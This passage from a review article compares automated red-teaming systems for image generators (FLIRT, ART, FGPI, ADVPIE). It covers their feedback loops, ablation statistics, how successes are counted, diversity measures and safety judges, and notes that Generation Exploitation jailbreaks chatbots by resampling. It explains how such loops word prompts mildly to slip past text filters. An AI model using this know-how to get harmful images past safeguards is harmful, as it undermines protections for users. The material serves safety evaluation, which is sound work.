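Ma and colleagues suggest instead that ADVPIE's critic gets less information in that case because the tuned model's pictures are of low quality, and that this explains the loss. This is plausible, since ADVPIE depends on descriptions of the picture and FLIRT uses only the score. But poor pictures should hurt ADVPIE in most categories, and it clearly beat FLIRT on harassment (46.7% to 27.2%) and sexual content (27.2% to 12.0%).

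The text filter may matter more. A prompt can openly describe a spam advertisement or a conspiracy theory without containing anything that a safety filter would flag, so FLIRT's blunt style does it little harm in those categories. The same style is likely to trip the filter for violence, where only 2.2% of FLIRT's prompts succeeded. Hate doesn't fit this pattern, since FLIRT reached 67.0% there, compared with 42.0% for ADVPIE.

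### Longer runs

The main test stops well before ADVPIE reaches its best performance. In a longer experiment on the tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate fell slightly at first, then rose until about round 250 and levelled off. Ma and colleagues attribute the early fall to a lack of feedback in the first rounds.

This is better evidence of learning than FGPI's cumulative rate, which could only go up. ADVPIE's runs continue after a success, so its rate could have stayed flat.

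But the rate can also rise because the writer finds one thing that works and repeats it. The paper contains no count of distinct prompts or measure of their variety, although preserving diversity is a stated aim of the word weighting. The three published runs suggest that variety is limited. One starts in a wax museum and stays there for all 20 rounds. The run about the doctor's visit moves to a disastrous operation in round 2 and hardly leaves it, which gives a developer roughly one fault to fix.

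The stored list encourages this, because it keeps returning the writer to the same few prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues argue that any system that edits one prompt at a time will explore poorly. They found that RPG-RT, another recent system, mostly repeated or recombined pieces of the handwritten prompts it started from. RISE stores general strategies for writing prompts instead of the prompts themselves, and applies the best strategies to new scenes. ADVPIE's memory holds only particular prompts and the average scores of particular words, so it has no direct way to apply what worked in the operating theatre to a different setting.

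## What a written critique adds to a score

FLIRT works from scores alone, ART from critiques alone, and ADVPIE from both. A critique takes an extra model call in every round, so it is worth adding only if it gives the prompt writer information that a classifier's score doesn't. Xu and colleagues think it does, arguing that FLIRT's prompt writer has no understanding of what the images contain, so its revisions have little direction.

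### Naming what is in the picture

A written critique can show why an image scored 0.5 in the red umbrella test, for example because it contains a black umbrella or a red awning.

*PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improves ordinary image prompts, using one vision-language model both to diagnose the picture and to rewrite the prompt. For a prompt about a child flying a kite in a sunny park, the diagnosis was that the child seemed to float and the kite was plain white. The new prompt has the child running with a colourful kite. Nothing in the original prompt suggested either fault, so the model must have found them in the picture.

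But critics also misread pictures. In ADVPIE, the critic gives the description, the score and the reason in one reply, so a misreading at the start probably affects all three.

A critique is more useful as a check when its errors are independent of the score's. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) describes a test on dialogue systems in which researchers flipped 20%, 40% and 60% of an external evaluation signal. Written feedback on each turn of the conversation, which didn't depend on that signal, made up for some of the noise.

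Yes-or-no answers can also identify what a picture contains, without free text. *VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) breaks a prompt into small yes-or-no questions, which a vision-language model answers by examining the picture. For the umbrella test, the answers might be yes for the woman, the rain and the umbrella, and no for the colour red. These four scores locate the fault as well as a critique would.

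VisualPrompter then adds detail about the missing items only. Averaged over four image generators and two benchmarks, the share of "yes" answers rose from 78.4% to 83.0%. Three trained prompt rewriters that don't check the picture lowered it. (The models that gave the feedback and graded the final pictures both belong to the Qwen2-VL family, which may have helped.)

A list of questions written from the prompt, before anyone has seen the image, can miss details the prompt didn't mention, such as the color of a passing bus. A critic can mention anything in the image, and in red teaming the most useful clue may be a detail that appeared by chance.

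This advantage shrinks when the prompt writer also receives the picture, as in FGPI and ADVPIE. The critique then contains little that the prompt writer couldn't have worked out from the picture, although a separate critic may notice things the prompt writer misses.

### Suggesting what to change

A critic can also propose a change, such as moving the woman out into the rain. This helps only if the advice is specific and the prompt writer follows it. The published examples from ART and FGPI don't clearly show both.

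Even good advice is a guess about how the target model will respond. Adding rain to the prompt seems a sensible way to get an umbrella into the scene, but a particular generator might draw people in hooded raincoats instead. The critic can't know this because it has seen only the previous picture. The next picture shows whether the advice worked, and a score is a convenient way to record the result.

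Scores alone also give some direction when the prompt writer can compare them, as ADVPIE's prompt writer can for the last two prompts. A loop might therefore use critiques to suggest changes and scores to decide which ones to keep. The critique's value would then depend on how much better its suggestions are than the changes the prompt writer would have tried without it.

### Telling an explicit prompt from a mild picture

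An attempt can fail because the prompt is too explicit or because the picture is too mild. A single number, such as ADVPIE's combined score, may not show which.

Two separate scores, or FGPI's separate verdicts on the prompt and the picture, can show the problem as directly as a written critique can. A critique adds something here only if it identifies the phrase that revealed the prompt's purpose, which neither verdict can do.

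### ADVPIE with parts removed

Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test of these arguments. They removed individual parts of ADVPIE and measured the effect for one category, sexual content, on one target model, the safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The table gives success rates as judged by Gemma3-4B and by LLaVA Guard, another vision-language model. The next column shows the share of prompts that passed the text filter, and the last column shows how many of those prompts produced an image that Gemma judged harmful.

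| Version of ADVPIE | Success, Gemma | Success, LLaVA Guard | Passed the text filter | Harmful picture, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 37.7% | 36.7% | 54.8% | 68.7% |
| Without written reasons | 30.5% | 28.8% | 47.2% | 64.7% |
| Without score-based guidance | 21.8% | 21.3% | 37.8% | 57.7% |
| Without any structured feedback | 27.3% | 25.7% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| Without word weighting | 24.5% | 25.2% | 45.2% | 54.2% |

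Score-based guidance consists of the list of the most harmful results so far and the comparison of the last two prompts. The version without structured feedback omits both, along with the written reasons, but its prompt writer apparently still receives the picture.

Adding written reasons raised the success rate from 30.5% to 37.7% when the guidance was present. Without the guidance, the version with reasons reached only 21.8%, lower than the 27.3% with no structured feedback. In this test, the reasons seem to have helped only when the prompt writer also had earlier successes to work from.

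Ma and colleagues suggest that without examples of successful prompts, the prompt writer drifts towards prompts that are either ineffective or too explicit. The low share of prompts that passed the text filter is consistent with their being too explicit. In the umbrella test, when the critique says the image has no red umbrella, the obvious response is to ask for one, but the prompt judge will reject that prompt. The prompt writer can learn from an earlier successful prompt how to get a red umbrella without naming it.

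Removing the critic's written reasons reduced the number of successes by 43 out of 600 prompts. If the share of harmful pictures among the accepted prompts had stayed the same, the drop in accepted prompts would have accounted for about 32 of those. Most of the benefit therefore came from milder wording rather than more effective pictures. This is odd because the prompt writer doesn't appear to receive the critic's reasons for its verdict on the prompt.

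This experiment doesn't cleanly separate critique from scores. Every version except the last still uses the critic's scores to weight words, so even the version without structured feedback gets some guidance from them. Removing the score-based guidance also removes a set of worked examples, which may matter more than the scores used to choose them.

ADVPIE's advantage also depends on the category. On this target model, it beat all three of the other systems that Ma and colleagues tested in two categories. Its lead was 15.8 percentage points in sexual content but only 0.3 points in violence. In each of the other nine categories, it trailed at least one of those systems.

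The full system's 37.7% is also its result in the main test. If the researchers chose the category after seeing those results, some of that high rate may be luck, and removing any part of the system would then appear to make it perform worse.

### How much a seven-point gap can bear

All the success rates under Gemma correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 600, which fits 30 seeds with 20 rounds each. The full system had 226 successes, and the version without written reasons had 183. If all the prompts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

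√(0.377 × 0.623 / 600 + 0.305 × 0.695 / 600) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.2-point gap would then run from 1.8 to 12.5 points, which excludes zero.

But each prompt in a run builds on the previous ones. A run that finds a productive scene early can succeed many times with it, while another may never find one. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

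1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts in a run (20 here) and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same run.

| Correlation within a run | Equivalent number of independent prompts | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1.8 to 12.5 |
| 0.05 | 308 | -0.3 to 14.6 |
| 0.1 | 207 | -1.9 to 16.3 |
| 0.3 | 90 | -6.7 to 21.0 |

The interval includes zero if the correlation is just over 0.04 or higher. The paper gives no results for individual seeds, so the actual correlation is unknown, but it is probably higher because the published runs tend to stay with one scene. Comparing the two versions seed by seed might narrow the interval if they started from the same seeds. The similar gap under LLaVA Guard isn't independent confirmation because both judges assessed the same runs.

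The 15.8-point loss from removing the score-based guidance is more secure, since it would remain significant up to a correlation of about 0.45. The 5.5-point gap between critique without guidance and no structured feedback is much less secure, since a correlation of 0.02 would make it insignificant. So the guidance very likely matters, the written reasons may well help, and the apparent harm from critique alone could easily be chance.

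### FLIRT against ART, twice

Comparing FLIRT with ART might seem to settle the matter. Two papers include such a comparison, and they disagree.

Xu and colleagues had ART and FLIRT each produce 560 prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. ART succeeded with 285 of them (50.9%) and FLIRT with 178 (31.8%). FLIRT did better when the wording of the prompt was ignored, with 392 of its prompts (70.0%) producing an unsafe picture, compared with 316 of ART's (56.4%).

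ART led because the text detectors passed 519 of its prompts and only 306 of FLIRT's. Among the prompts that passed, FLIRT's were slightly more likely to produce an unsafe picture (58.2%, compared with 54.9% for ART's). FLIRT started from safe prompts in this test, but its score apparently depended only on the pictures, so there was no penalty for making the prompts more explicit.

Ma and colleagues ran FLIRT with the combined score that ADVPIE uses, which penalises explicit prompts. With Gemma as the judge, FLIRT then beat ART on all four open models, for example by 50.1% to 45.1% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but trailed slightly on the commercial API, with 38.3% to ART's 40.1%. With LLaVA Guard as the judge, FLIRT also came first on the open models and ART came first on the API.

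The new score is probably part of the explanation, but other things changed too. Ma and colleagues say they used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA as the underlying model for every method, while the original FLIRT mainly used a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. They also filtered out explicit prompts in every round. If FLIRT's new scores came from Gemma, as ADVPIE's do, Gemma guided FLIRT and also evaluated the results.

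The harm categories differed as well. Xu and colleagues used ART's seven, whereas Ma and colleagues added four that ART's models had never trained on. Averaging the two groups separately, with Gemma as the judge, changes the picture:

| Target model | FLIRT, ART's seven categories | ART, same seven | FLIRT, other four | ART, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25.3% | 22.5% | 47.1% | 19.2% |
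| Safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 24.2% | 23.3% | 40.0% | 18.2% |
| Stable Diffusion API | 35.4% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 34.1% |

On the two safety-tuned models, most of FLIRT's lead comes from the added categories, and the systems are nearly level on ART's original seven. On the API, ART is ahead on those seven and behind on the rest. Human ratings don't clearly favour either system. On FLUX.1-schnell, where FLIRT led by 5.5 points in Gemma's scoring, at least two of three human raters judged the result a success in 5.0% of cases for FLIRT and 5.5% for ART.

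These results don't show that scores are better than critiques. ART's training did little to make its critic use the picture, so ART is a weak baseline for comparison with any system without a critic. The two systems also differ in their prompt writers, their training and their starting prompts.

A system without a critic performed about as well as one built around a critic once the first system's score covered both the prompt and the picture. This weakens the argument that only a critique can separate an explicit prompt from a mild picture. Two other red-teaming systems, RPG-RT and GenBreak, also work without a critique, but they do so by training the prompt writer on scored outcomes.

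### Evidence from prompt optimisation

Researchers who improve prompts for ordinary purposes have compared written feedback with scores more often. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that language carries much more information per attempt than a single number. Their system, also called GEPA, improves a language model's instructions for tasks such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. A model reads a record of several attempts, with written feedback and scores, and revises the instructions.

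The main comparison is with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the language model itself and learns only from scores. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average result over six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 trial runs per task on average. GRPO reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per task. GRPO did better on one task, a set of competition mathematics problems.

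This is good evidence that a system with written feedback can learn from fewer attempts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. GEPA rewrites instructions while the other method changes the model, and GEPA's reflecting model also receives the scores.

The GEPA paper includes a closer comparison, run on GPT-4.1 Mini. MIPROv2, which chooses instructions and examples by their scores, averaged 58.7, while GEPA averaged 65.2. TextGrad and Trace, which revise prompts using written feedback, averaged 59.1 and 56.3, so written feedback alone evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage.

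Much of GEPA's lead may come from how it uses scores. Agrawal and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing which version to revise next. Always revising the version with the best overall score improved the average over four tasks by 6.1 points, and keeping a small pool of the top scorers improved it by 5.1.

GEPA's own rule, which chooses among versions that are best on at least one training example, improved the average by 12.4 points. That was about twice the gain from either of the other two rules, even though the written feedback worked the same way in all three cases. ADVPIE's list of the most harmful results is closest to the weakest of the three rules, which keeps a pool of top scorers.

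Work on image prompts suggests a smaller benefit from feedback about the picture. Tang and colleagues tested the same models with and without a first picture and a diagnosis of it. For Qwen3-VL-8B without further training, the feedback improved three of five measures of image quality and worsened two.

For the fully trained PRISM model, all five improved slightly. On ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people will prefer, the original prompts scored 0.989. PRISM's rewrites scored 1.218 without a picture and 1.285 with one. About three quarters of the total gain came from rewriting the prompt without a picture.

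Tang and colleagues also compared three earlier systems on TIFA, which asks questions about each picture to check whether it matches the prompt. The original prompts scored 76.1. OPT2I, which revises prompts to raise a score for how well the picture matches the prompt, reached 85.1. The other two systems use a vision-language model to identify what is missing. TIR scored lower than OPT2I, at 82.4, and VisualPrompter scored higher, at 87.8. The three were almost level on a second benchmark.

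These results may understate the value of a critique in red teaming. Ordinary users often write short, vague prompts, and adding detail to those is a good idea regardless of what the first image looked like. A red-teaming prompt has to produce something it doesn't mention, and the prompt writer has no equally dependable way to achieve that without knowing what the first image showed.

*Reflect-DiT* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025) compared selection with written feedback under the same limit on the number of pictures. Its image generator scored 0.62 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Generating 20 pictures and keeping the best raised the score to 0.75. Generating up to 20 in sequence, with written feedback on earlier ones, raised it to 0.81. Selection alone thus accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

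The feedback helped most with object position (0.66 compared with 0.54) and made no difference to colour. But *Reflect-DiT* gives the feedback directly to an image generator that the researchers trained to use it. A red-teaming loop can't retrain its target model and can pass on feedback only through a new prompt, so it may well gain less from it.

### The critic with the wrong picture

The experiment closest to isolating a critic's effect comes from a different field. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that writes short programs to control simulated machines. A critic examines a picture of how a program behaved and writes a diagnosis. A second model then revises the program using the diagnosis, without ever receiving the picture.

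Wang tested the critic on Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that the program must swing upwards. In different versions, the critic received the correct picture, a picture from another program, or a blank one. Another version had no critic, and its rewriting model received only the numerical results. Every version was allowed the same number of model calls, so the one without a critic could use more of them to write programs.

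| What the critic received | Average calls to reach the target | Final score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct picture | 5.5 | -0.135 |
| A picture from another program | 14.7 | -0.143 |
| A blank picture | 9.5 | -0.139 |
| No critic, numerical results only | 10.3 | -0.137 |

The critic with the correct picture reached the target in about half as many calls as the version without a critic. A blank picture gave almost the same result as no critic, so the benefit came from the picture's content and not from an extra step of reasoning. The search was slowest with the wrong picture, which suggests that a misleading critique can be worse than none, although Wang doesn't test that difference directly.

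All ten runs of every version eventually reached the target, and the final scores with the correct picture and without a critic were too close to distinguish. The critic mainly saved time, and it needed enough rounds to be worthwhile. In a separate test limited to 20 model calls, the versions with and without a critic each solved the task in six of ten runs.

The effect may be smaller in image red teaming, for two reasons. Wang designed the pictures to make failures visible, for example by plotting the machine's movement, while ordinary generated images aren't designed to show what went wrong. Wang's critic also had 235 billion parameters in the main experiments, compared with 4 billion for ADVPIE's.

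### An experiment that would isolate the critic

A similar experiment would work well with ADVPIE because its models need no training for the task. It would keep the prompt writer and the scores the same and vary only the critique:

- In one version, the prompt writer receives the scores and nothing else about the picture.
- In another, it also receives a critique of the picture.
- In a control version, it receives the scores and a critique of a different picture, taken from another run in the same harm category.

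If the correct critique beats both the mismatched critique and the scores alone, the prompt writer is benefiting from what the critic found in the picture. If the correct and mismatched critiques work equally well and both beat the scores alone, the benefit comes from general advice or reminders of the goal, which a fixed instruction could supply without the work of generating critiques. If the mismatched critique does worse than the scores alone, misread pictures seriously hurt the prompt writer's results, and a developer should check the critic's accuracy before using it.

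The mismatched critique should come from a picture with a similar score. Otherwise, the prompt writer might receive a high score alongside a critique that describes its picture as a complete failure, and that contradiction could itself lower the success rate. The critique should also not state the score, so that the versions differ only in the description and the advice.

Every version should generate the same number of pictures, counting the ones that only the critic examines. The final judge should be a different model from the critic.

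The test should also vary two features of ADVPIE that could change the answer: the list of earlier successes and the prompt writer's access to the picture. Each version should run with and without the list, because the published results hint that a critique helps only when the prompt writer has one. Each version should also run with and without the picture. Runs without it would measure the critic's full contribution, and runs with it would show whether a critique still helps a prompt writer that can examine the picture itself.

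The number of seeds matters more than the number of rounds. With 20 rounds per seed, each version would need roughly 100 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points if the correlation within a run is 0.1, and roughly 230 if it is 0.3. Comparing versions on the same seeds could reduce these numbers. The published ablation used 30 seeds, but ADVPIE's main test already has 330 across its 11 categories.

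## How successes are counted

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 57.9% for ART, and Xu and colleagues report 76.6% for FGPI within three rounds. These percentages have different denominators, since ART's is the share of all its prompts that succeeded and FGPI's is the share of runs in which at least one prompt succeeded.

| System | Pictures per prompt | When a run stops | Denominator |
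|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | 1 | After 1,000 rounds | All prompts written, however explicit |
| ART | 5, drawn after the run and only for safe prompts | After 50 rounds | All prompts written |
| FGPI | 5 | At the first success or the round limit | All runs, one per seed |
| ADVPIE | 3 | After 20 rounds | Apparently all prompts written |

Suppose a run of the red umbrella test produces 20 prompts. The prompt judge rejects four of them for mentioning an umbrella. Eight of the other 16 produce a red umbrella, the first in round 3. The success rate is 40% over all prompts or 50% over the safe ones. Under FGPI's rule, the run would have stopped in round 3 and counted as one success out of one, or 100%.

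FGPI's successes look less impressive when they are counted prompt by prompt, as ART's are. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, only about 30% of its rewrites within three rounds succeeded.

FGPI stops working on a seed once it succeeds, so all its rewrites are for seeds that have already failed at least once. A lower success rate therefore doesn't make FGPI worse than ART.

### Safe prompts or all prompts

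In ART's hate category on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt judges rated 221 of 255 prompts safe, and 134 of those produced a harmful picture. Li and colleagues report the success rate both as a share of the safe prompts (60.6%) and as a share of all prompts (52.5%).

The difference is much larger for Groot, the system that replaces unsafe words. The judges rated only two of its 33 prompts for sexual content as safe. Both succeeded, so its success rate is 100% if only safe prompts are counted and 6% if all 33 are.

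The rate for safe prompts estimates how often the target model fails when a request looks harmless. The rate for all prompts also reflects how well the prompt writer avoids explicit wording. A developer who discards rejected prompts before generating images may care more about the rate for safe prompts, but that rate is unreliable when it is based on only two prompts.

### Several chances per prompt

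ART, FGPI and ADVPIE count a prompt as a success if any one of its pictures is harmful. If each picture has the same chance *q* of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* pictures is flagged is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

For example, a success rate of 30% with three pictures per prompt, as in ADVPIE, would become about 45% with five, as in ART and FGPI, with the same prompts and target model.

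False alarms accumulate in the same way. When Li and colleagues tested ordinary photo captions, 248 passed the prompt judges, and 16 (6.5%) of these had at least one flagged picture out of five. A false-alarm rate of 1.3% per picture would produce about this result, since 1 − 0.987⁵ is 6.3%. The judges raised 24 alarms over the 1,240 pictures, some perhaps about the same picture, which is consistent with a rate of 1.3% to 1.9%.

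FGPI draws five pictures for the seed and five for each rewrite, or up to 20 per run within three rounds. At a false-alarm rate of 1.3% per picture, a run that used only harmless captions would have a 23% chance of a false success after 20 pictures and a 51% chance after ten rounds and 55 pictures. A similar false-alarm rate is plausible for FGPI because it uses five of ART's six image judges, and the sixth flagged none of the captions. The 23% and 51% figures are probably somewhat too high, because false alarms tend to cluster on the same prompts.

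### Trying again without a critique

A run that stops at its first success is also more likely to succeed if the tester repeats prompts. If a prompt fails, the tester can generate five more pictures from it, and the new noise may produce a harmful one.

In Xu and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 30.4% of the unmodified seeds produced a flagged picture, and FGPI reached 77.9% after three rounds. Three independent tries with the seeds' 30.4% chance would succeed at most 66% of the time, and four at most 76%. Four tries is the fairer comparison because a three-round FGPI run includes the seed as well as three rewrites.

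The table extends this comparison to other round limits and to the runs in which FGPI wrote its own first prompt. All figures include flagged pictures whether or not the prompt passed the text detectors.

| Rounds | Tries | FGPI with seeds | Upper limit for repeats | FGPI without seeds | Upper limit for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 49.1% | 51.5% | 53.9% | 61.8% |
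| 3 | 4 | 77.9% | 76.5% | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 6 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 11 | 98.8% | 98.1% | not reported | not reported |

With seeds, FGPI's rate stays within about 2.5 percentage points of the limit. On the other four open models, its rate after three rounds is within 2 points of the corresponding limit.

The limits overstate what simple repetition can achieve, however, because extra tries help most when all seeds have the same chance of success, and seeds differ. In the extreme case, 30.4% of the seeds would always work and the rest never would, so repetition would achieve nothing. If half the seeds had a 10% chance and the other half a 50.7% chance, the average would still be 30.4%, but four tries would succeed on only 64% of seeds.

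The text detectors flagged 30 of the 560 seeds, and those can never count as safe prompts, however often the tester repeats them. This lowers the limit on successes with safe prompts after four tries of the same seed to 71.4%, compared with FGPI's 76.6%. The remaining seeds surely differ in their chance of success too, so FGPI probably beats repeating the same seed by more than 5 points.

A tougher baseline would replace each failed seed with another gallery prompt from the same category. Each try would be a fresh draw, so only differences between categories would matter, not differences between individual seeds. Based on the seeds' success rates in each category, four draws would produce a flagged picture in about 75% of runs. FGPI's 77.9% is only 3 points higher, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

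In the runs without seeds, FGPI could also respond to a failure by writing another first prompt from new keywords, without using the picture. At least one of four such prompts would succeed in up to 85.4% of runs, whereas three rounds of critique and rewriting brought the rate to 80.2%. Differences between categories make the 85.4% an overestimate, but the published results don't rule out that starting over works as well as the loop.

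ADVPIE counts each close variation on a successful prompt as another success, so it rewards a different kind of repetition. These variations would not raise the count under FGPI's rule.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when differences between success rates support a conclusion. It compares red teaming to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% on the old one survive for three, the numbers don't show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

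They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates are meant to measure must be comparable. To check this, a tester has to specify what counts as a success, what population of requests the test represents, and what resources the attacker has, including the number of tries. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure its quantity.

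One example comes from jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to answer a harmful request that it should refuse. The paper introducing Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an older method called GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the randomness of the answers. It generated 392 answers per request and used the most promising one, whereas GCG generated only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

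Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of this experiment and found that the settings had little effect on a single answer's chance of success, which was about 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the answers became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

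Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large evaluation of 17 jailbreaking methods and sent each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The earlier evaluation had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best method. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable, but Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that sophisticated methods may do little better than repeating the request. They recommend that any method scored on its best result from many tries must beat this baseline.

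The same baseline would be easy to run on image generators because they start each picture from fresh noise. A tester would generate as many pictures from each unmodified seed prompt as the full loop generates per run, and judge them the same way.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of FGPI with ART is unfair by the first condition. They counted one ART prompt per seed, but FGPI could succeed with the seed itself or any of three rewrites. After one rewrite, FGPI had solved 264 of the 560 seeds, fewer than ART's 285. If ART had made four independent attempts per seed at its measured success rate of 50.9%, it could have solved up to 94% of the seeds. A fairer test would give both systems four prompts per seed and count a seed as solved if any of the four prompts worked.

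Ma and colleagues come closer to meeting this condition because they gave every system in their comparison 20 rounds and three pictures per prompt. The starting points still differed, since FLIRT used its own handwritten examples.

The test material can cause problems with the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that had inspired them. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline. ADVPIE's seeds about voting and flu shots have the same problem. Judges' errors also affect validity, especially if a judge makes more mistakes on one system's output than on another's.

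Comparisons between categories need similar care. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a set of requests about one kind of harm may be harder than a set about another. For example, ART's rate for violence may be higher than its rate for hate because its keywords for violence are easier to draw. Developers who use such differences to find a model's weak points, as Li and colleagues suggest, could therefore be misled. Comparing categories would be more meaningful if the prompts came from real users, in the proportions in which they occur.

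Not all red teaming needs a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that serve only as an "existence proof", which look for examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. If a developer wants to know whether a harmless request can produce a bloody picture, one confirmed example is enough. The relevant count is then the number of different faults the test finds.

### Whether the successes are different

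The papers measure variety in three ways. Mehrabi and colleagues report the share of unique prompts, which catches only exact repeats.

Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use a measure based on BLEU, which was originally a score for machine translation. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in one text also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU applies it to each prompt in turn, with all the other prompts as the references, and averages the results:

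Diversity = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ BLEU(*p*ᵢ, all prompts except *p*ᵢ).

A set of identical prompts gets 0, and a set of prompts with no words in common gets 1.

Li and colleagues also measure differences in meaning. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists and is 1 when the directions are the same. The diversity of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its prompts. Unlike Self-BLEU, this measure can detect that "a woman in heavy rain" and "a lady caught in a downpour" are nearly the same prompt.

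Self-BLEU also depends on the size of the set, because a larger set offers more chances for a matching phrase. Xu and colleagues found that FGPI's successful prompts were more diverse than the seeds, but each category had 80 seeds and at most 80 successes, so part of the difference may come from having fewer successes than seeds. Diversity scores also depend on which prompts are included. Xu and colleagues measured only successful prompts, while the share of unique prompts for FLIRT includes failures. With failures included, a system could look varied even if all its successes were alike.

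None of the three measures counts distinct faults. Suppose the target model adds a red umbrella to almost any rainy street. A prompt about a woman crossing a square in a downpour and another about commuters waiting for a tram during a thunderstorm share few words and describe different scenes, but they expose the same fault. Fixing it for one prompt will probably fix it for both.

Conversely, Self-BLEU would treat "a portrait of a nurse" and "a portrait of a judge" as almost the same prompt because they differ by one word, even though they could reveal different stereotypes.

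Xu and colleagues count strategies, which comes closer to what a developer needs because it groups prompts by the reason they are supposed to work. But one family of strategies could cover dozens of unrelated faults.

A more direct test would be to correct how the target model responds to one group of successful prompts, for example by further training, and then run the rest again. Prompts that stop working probably exploited the same fault as the first group. This takes much more work than computing Self-BLEU. Further training can also change a model in unintended ways, so the tester should check that it still draws ordinary requests properly.

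### What fixed categories leave out

A fixed list of categories also limits which faults a system can find, and ART's keywords leave gaps even within a category.

The keywords for hate include hostility towards Muslims, Jews and women, but only general terms such as "discrimination" and "stereotyping" would cover disabled or elderly people. The keywords for shocking content include natural disasters and extreme poverty, so a realistic news picture could fit the category. ADVPIE adds a category for deception, but its definition covers only major conspiracies and geopolitical misinformation, so a fake photograph of a fire at a local school would fall outside it. None of the lists has a category for realistic pictures of private individuals made without their consent.

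Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found similar limits. They conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", because the instructions determine which harms a test can find.

The researchers also tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and adapted each to three kinds of harm, described at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same language model wrote 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers ran these against five chatbots, for 22,500 attempts in total.

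Broad descriptions of the harm and very specific ones both led to more successes than descriptions in between. Success rates were also higher for instructions with examples and lower for instructions that defined the harm, but these effects are less certain than the effect of the level of detail because the five original texts differed in many ways at once. Feffer and colleagues also tested chatbots rather than image generators. Still, the results suggest that ART's rate for a category could change if someone rewrote its keywords, even if the target model stayed the same.

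These tests can't detect some faults under any category, because the success condition applies to one picture at a time. In Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues' example of the worship service, a single picture of people praying in a church is harmless. The fault shows only when a tester generates many pictures from the same prompt and all of them depict the same faith. An image judge that examines each picture separately would pass them all, and the loop would record no success.

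Testing for that kind of fault would need a different success condition. The image judge could receive 20 pictures from the same prompt and check how often each religion, sex or skin colour appears. The critic could describe what the pictures have in common, which would help the prompt writer find other requests with the same problem. Someone would still have to decide how much variety to expect, since a request for a service in a particular cathedral should produce pictures of only one faith.

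A tester could look for harms that nobody has listed by running part of the search without a category and asking the critic to report anything in the picture that a person might reasonably object to. People would then have to review its reports, because no existing classifier would be trained to recognise a new kind of harm.

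## Who decides that a prompt is benign and an image harmful

Every success rate depends on someone or something deciding that the prompt was benign and the picture harmful. The four systems rely on several kinds of judge:

- Small classifiers recognise a few fixed kinds of content. They include Q16, NudeNet and other detectors of sexual images, and the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion.
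- VLM judges examine a picture and answer a question about it. Gemma3-4B is a general-purpose model, while LLaVA Guard has extra training for safety decisions.
- Commercial services, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Google's SafeSearch, return a verdict without giving outsiders access to the model behind it.
- People read the prompt and look at the picture.

| System | Judges of the prompt | Judges of the image | How verdicts combine |
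|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | None in the main experiment | Q16 and NudeNet | One alarm is enough |
| ART | Three text classifiers and Llama Guard 2, a safety model from Meta | Six small classifiers | One alarm is enough |
| FGPI | Three text detectors | Five small classifiers | One alarm is enough |
| ADVPIE | OpenAI's moderation service, or the commercial API's own filter | Gemma3-4B, LLaVA Guard, SafeSearch, and people for a sample | A separate success rate for each |

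The small classifiers cover only fixed categories. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that neither Q16 nor NudeNet suits a category such as propaganda. A VLM judge can work from a description of almost any category. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes one that takes a written safety policy as input along with the image.

### One alarm is enough

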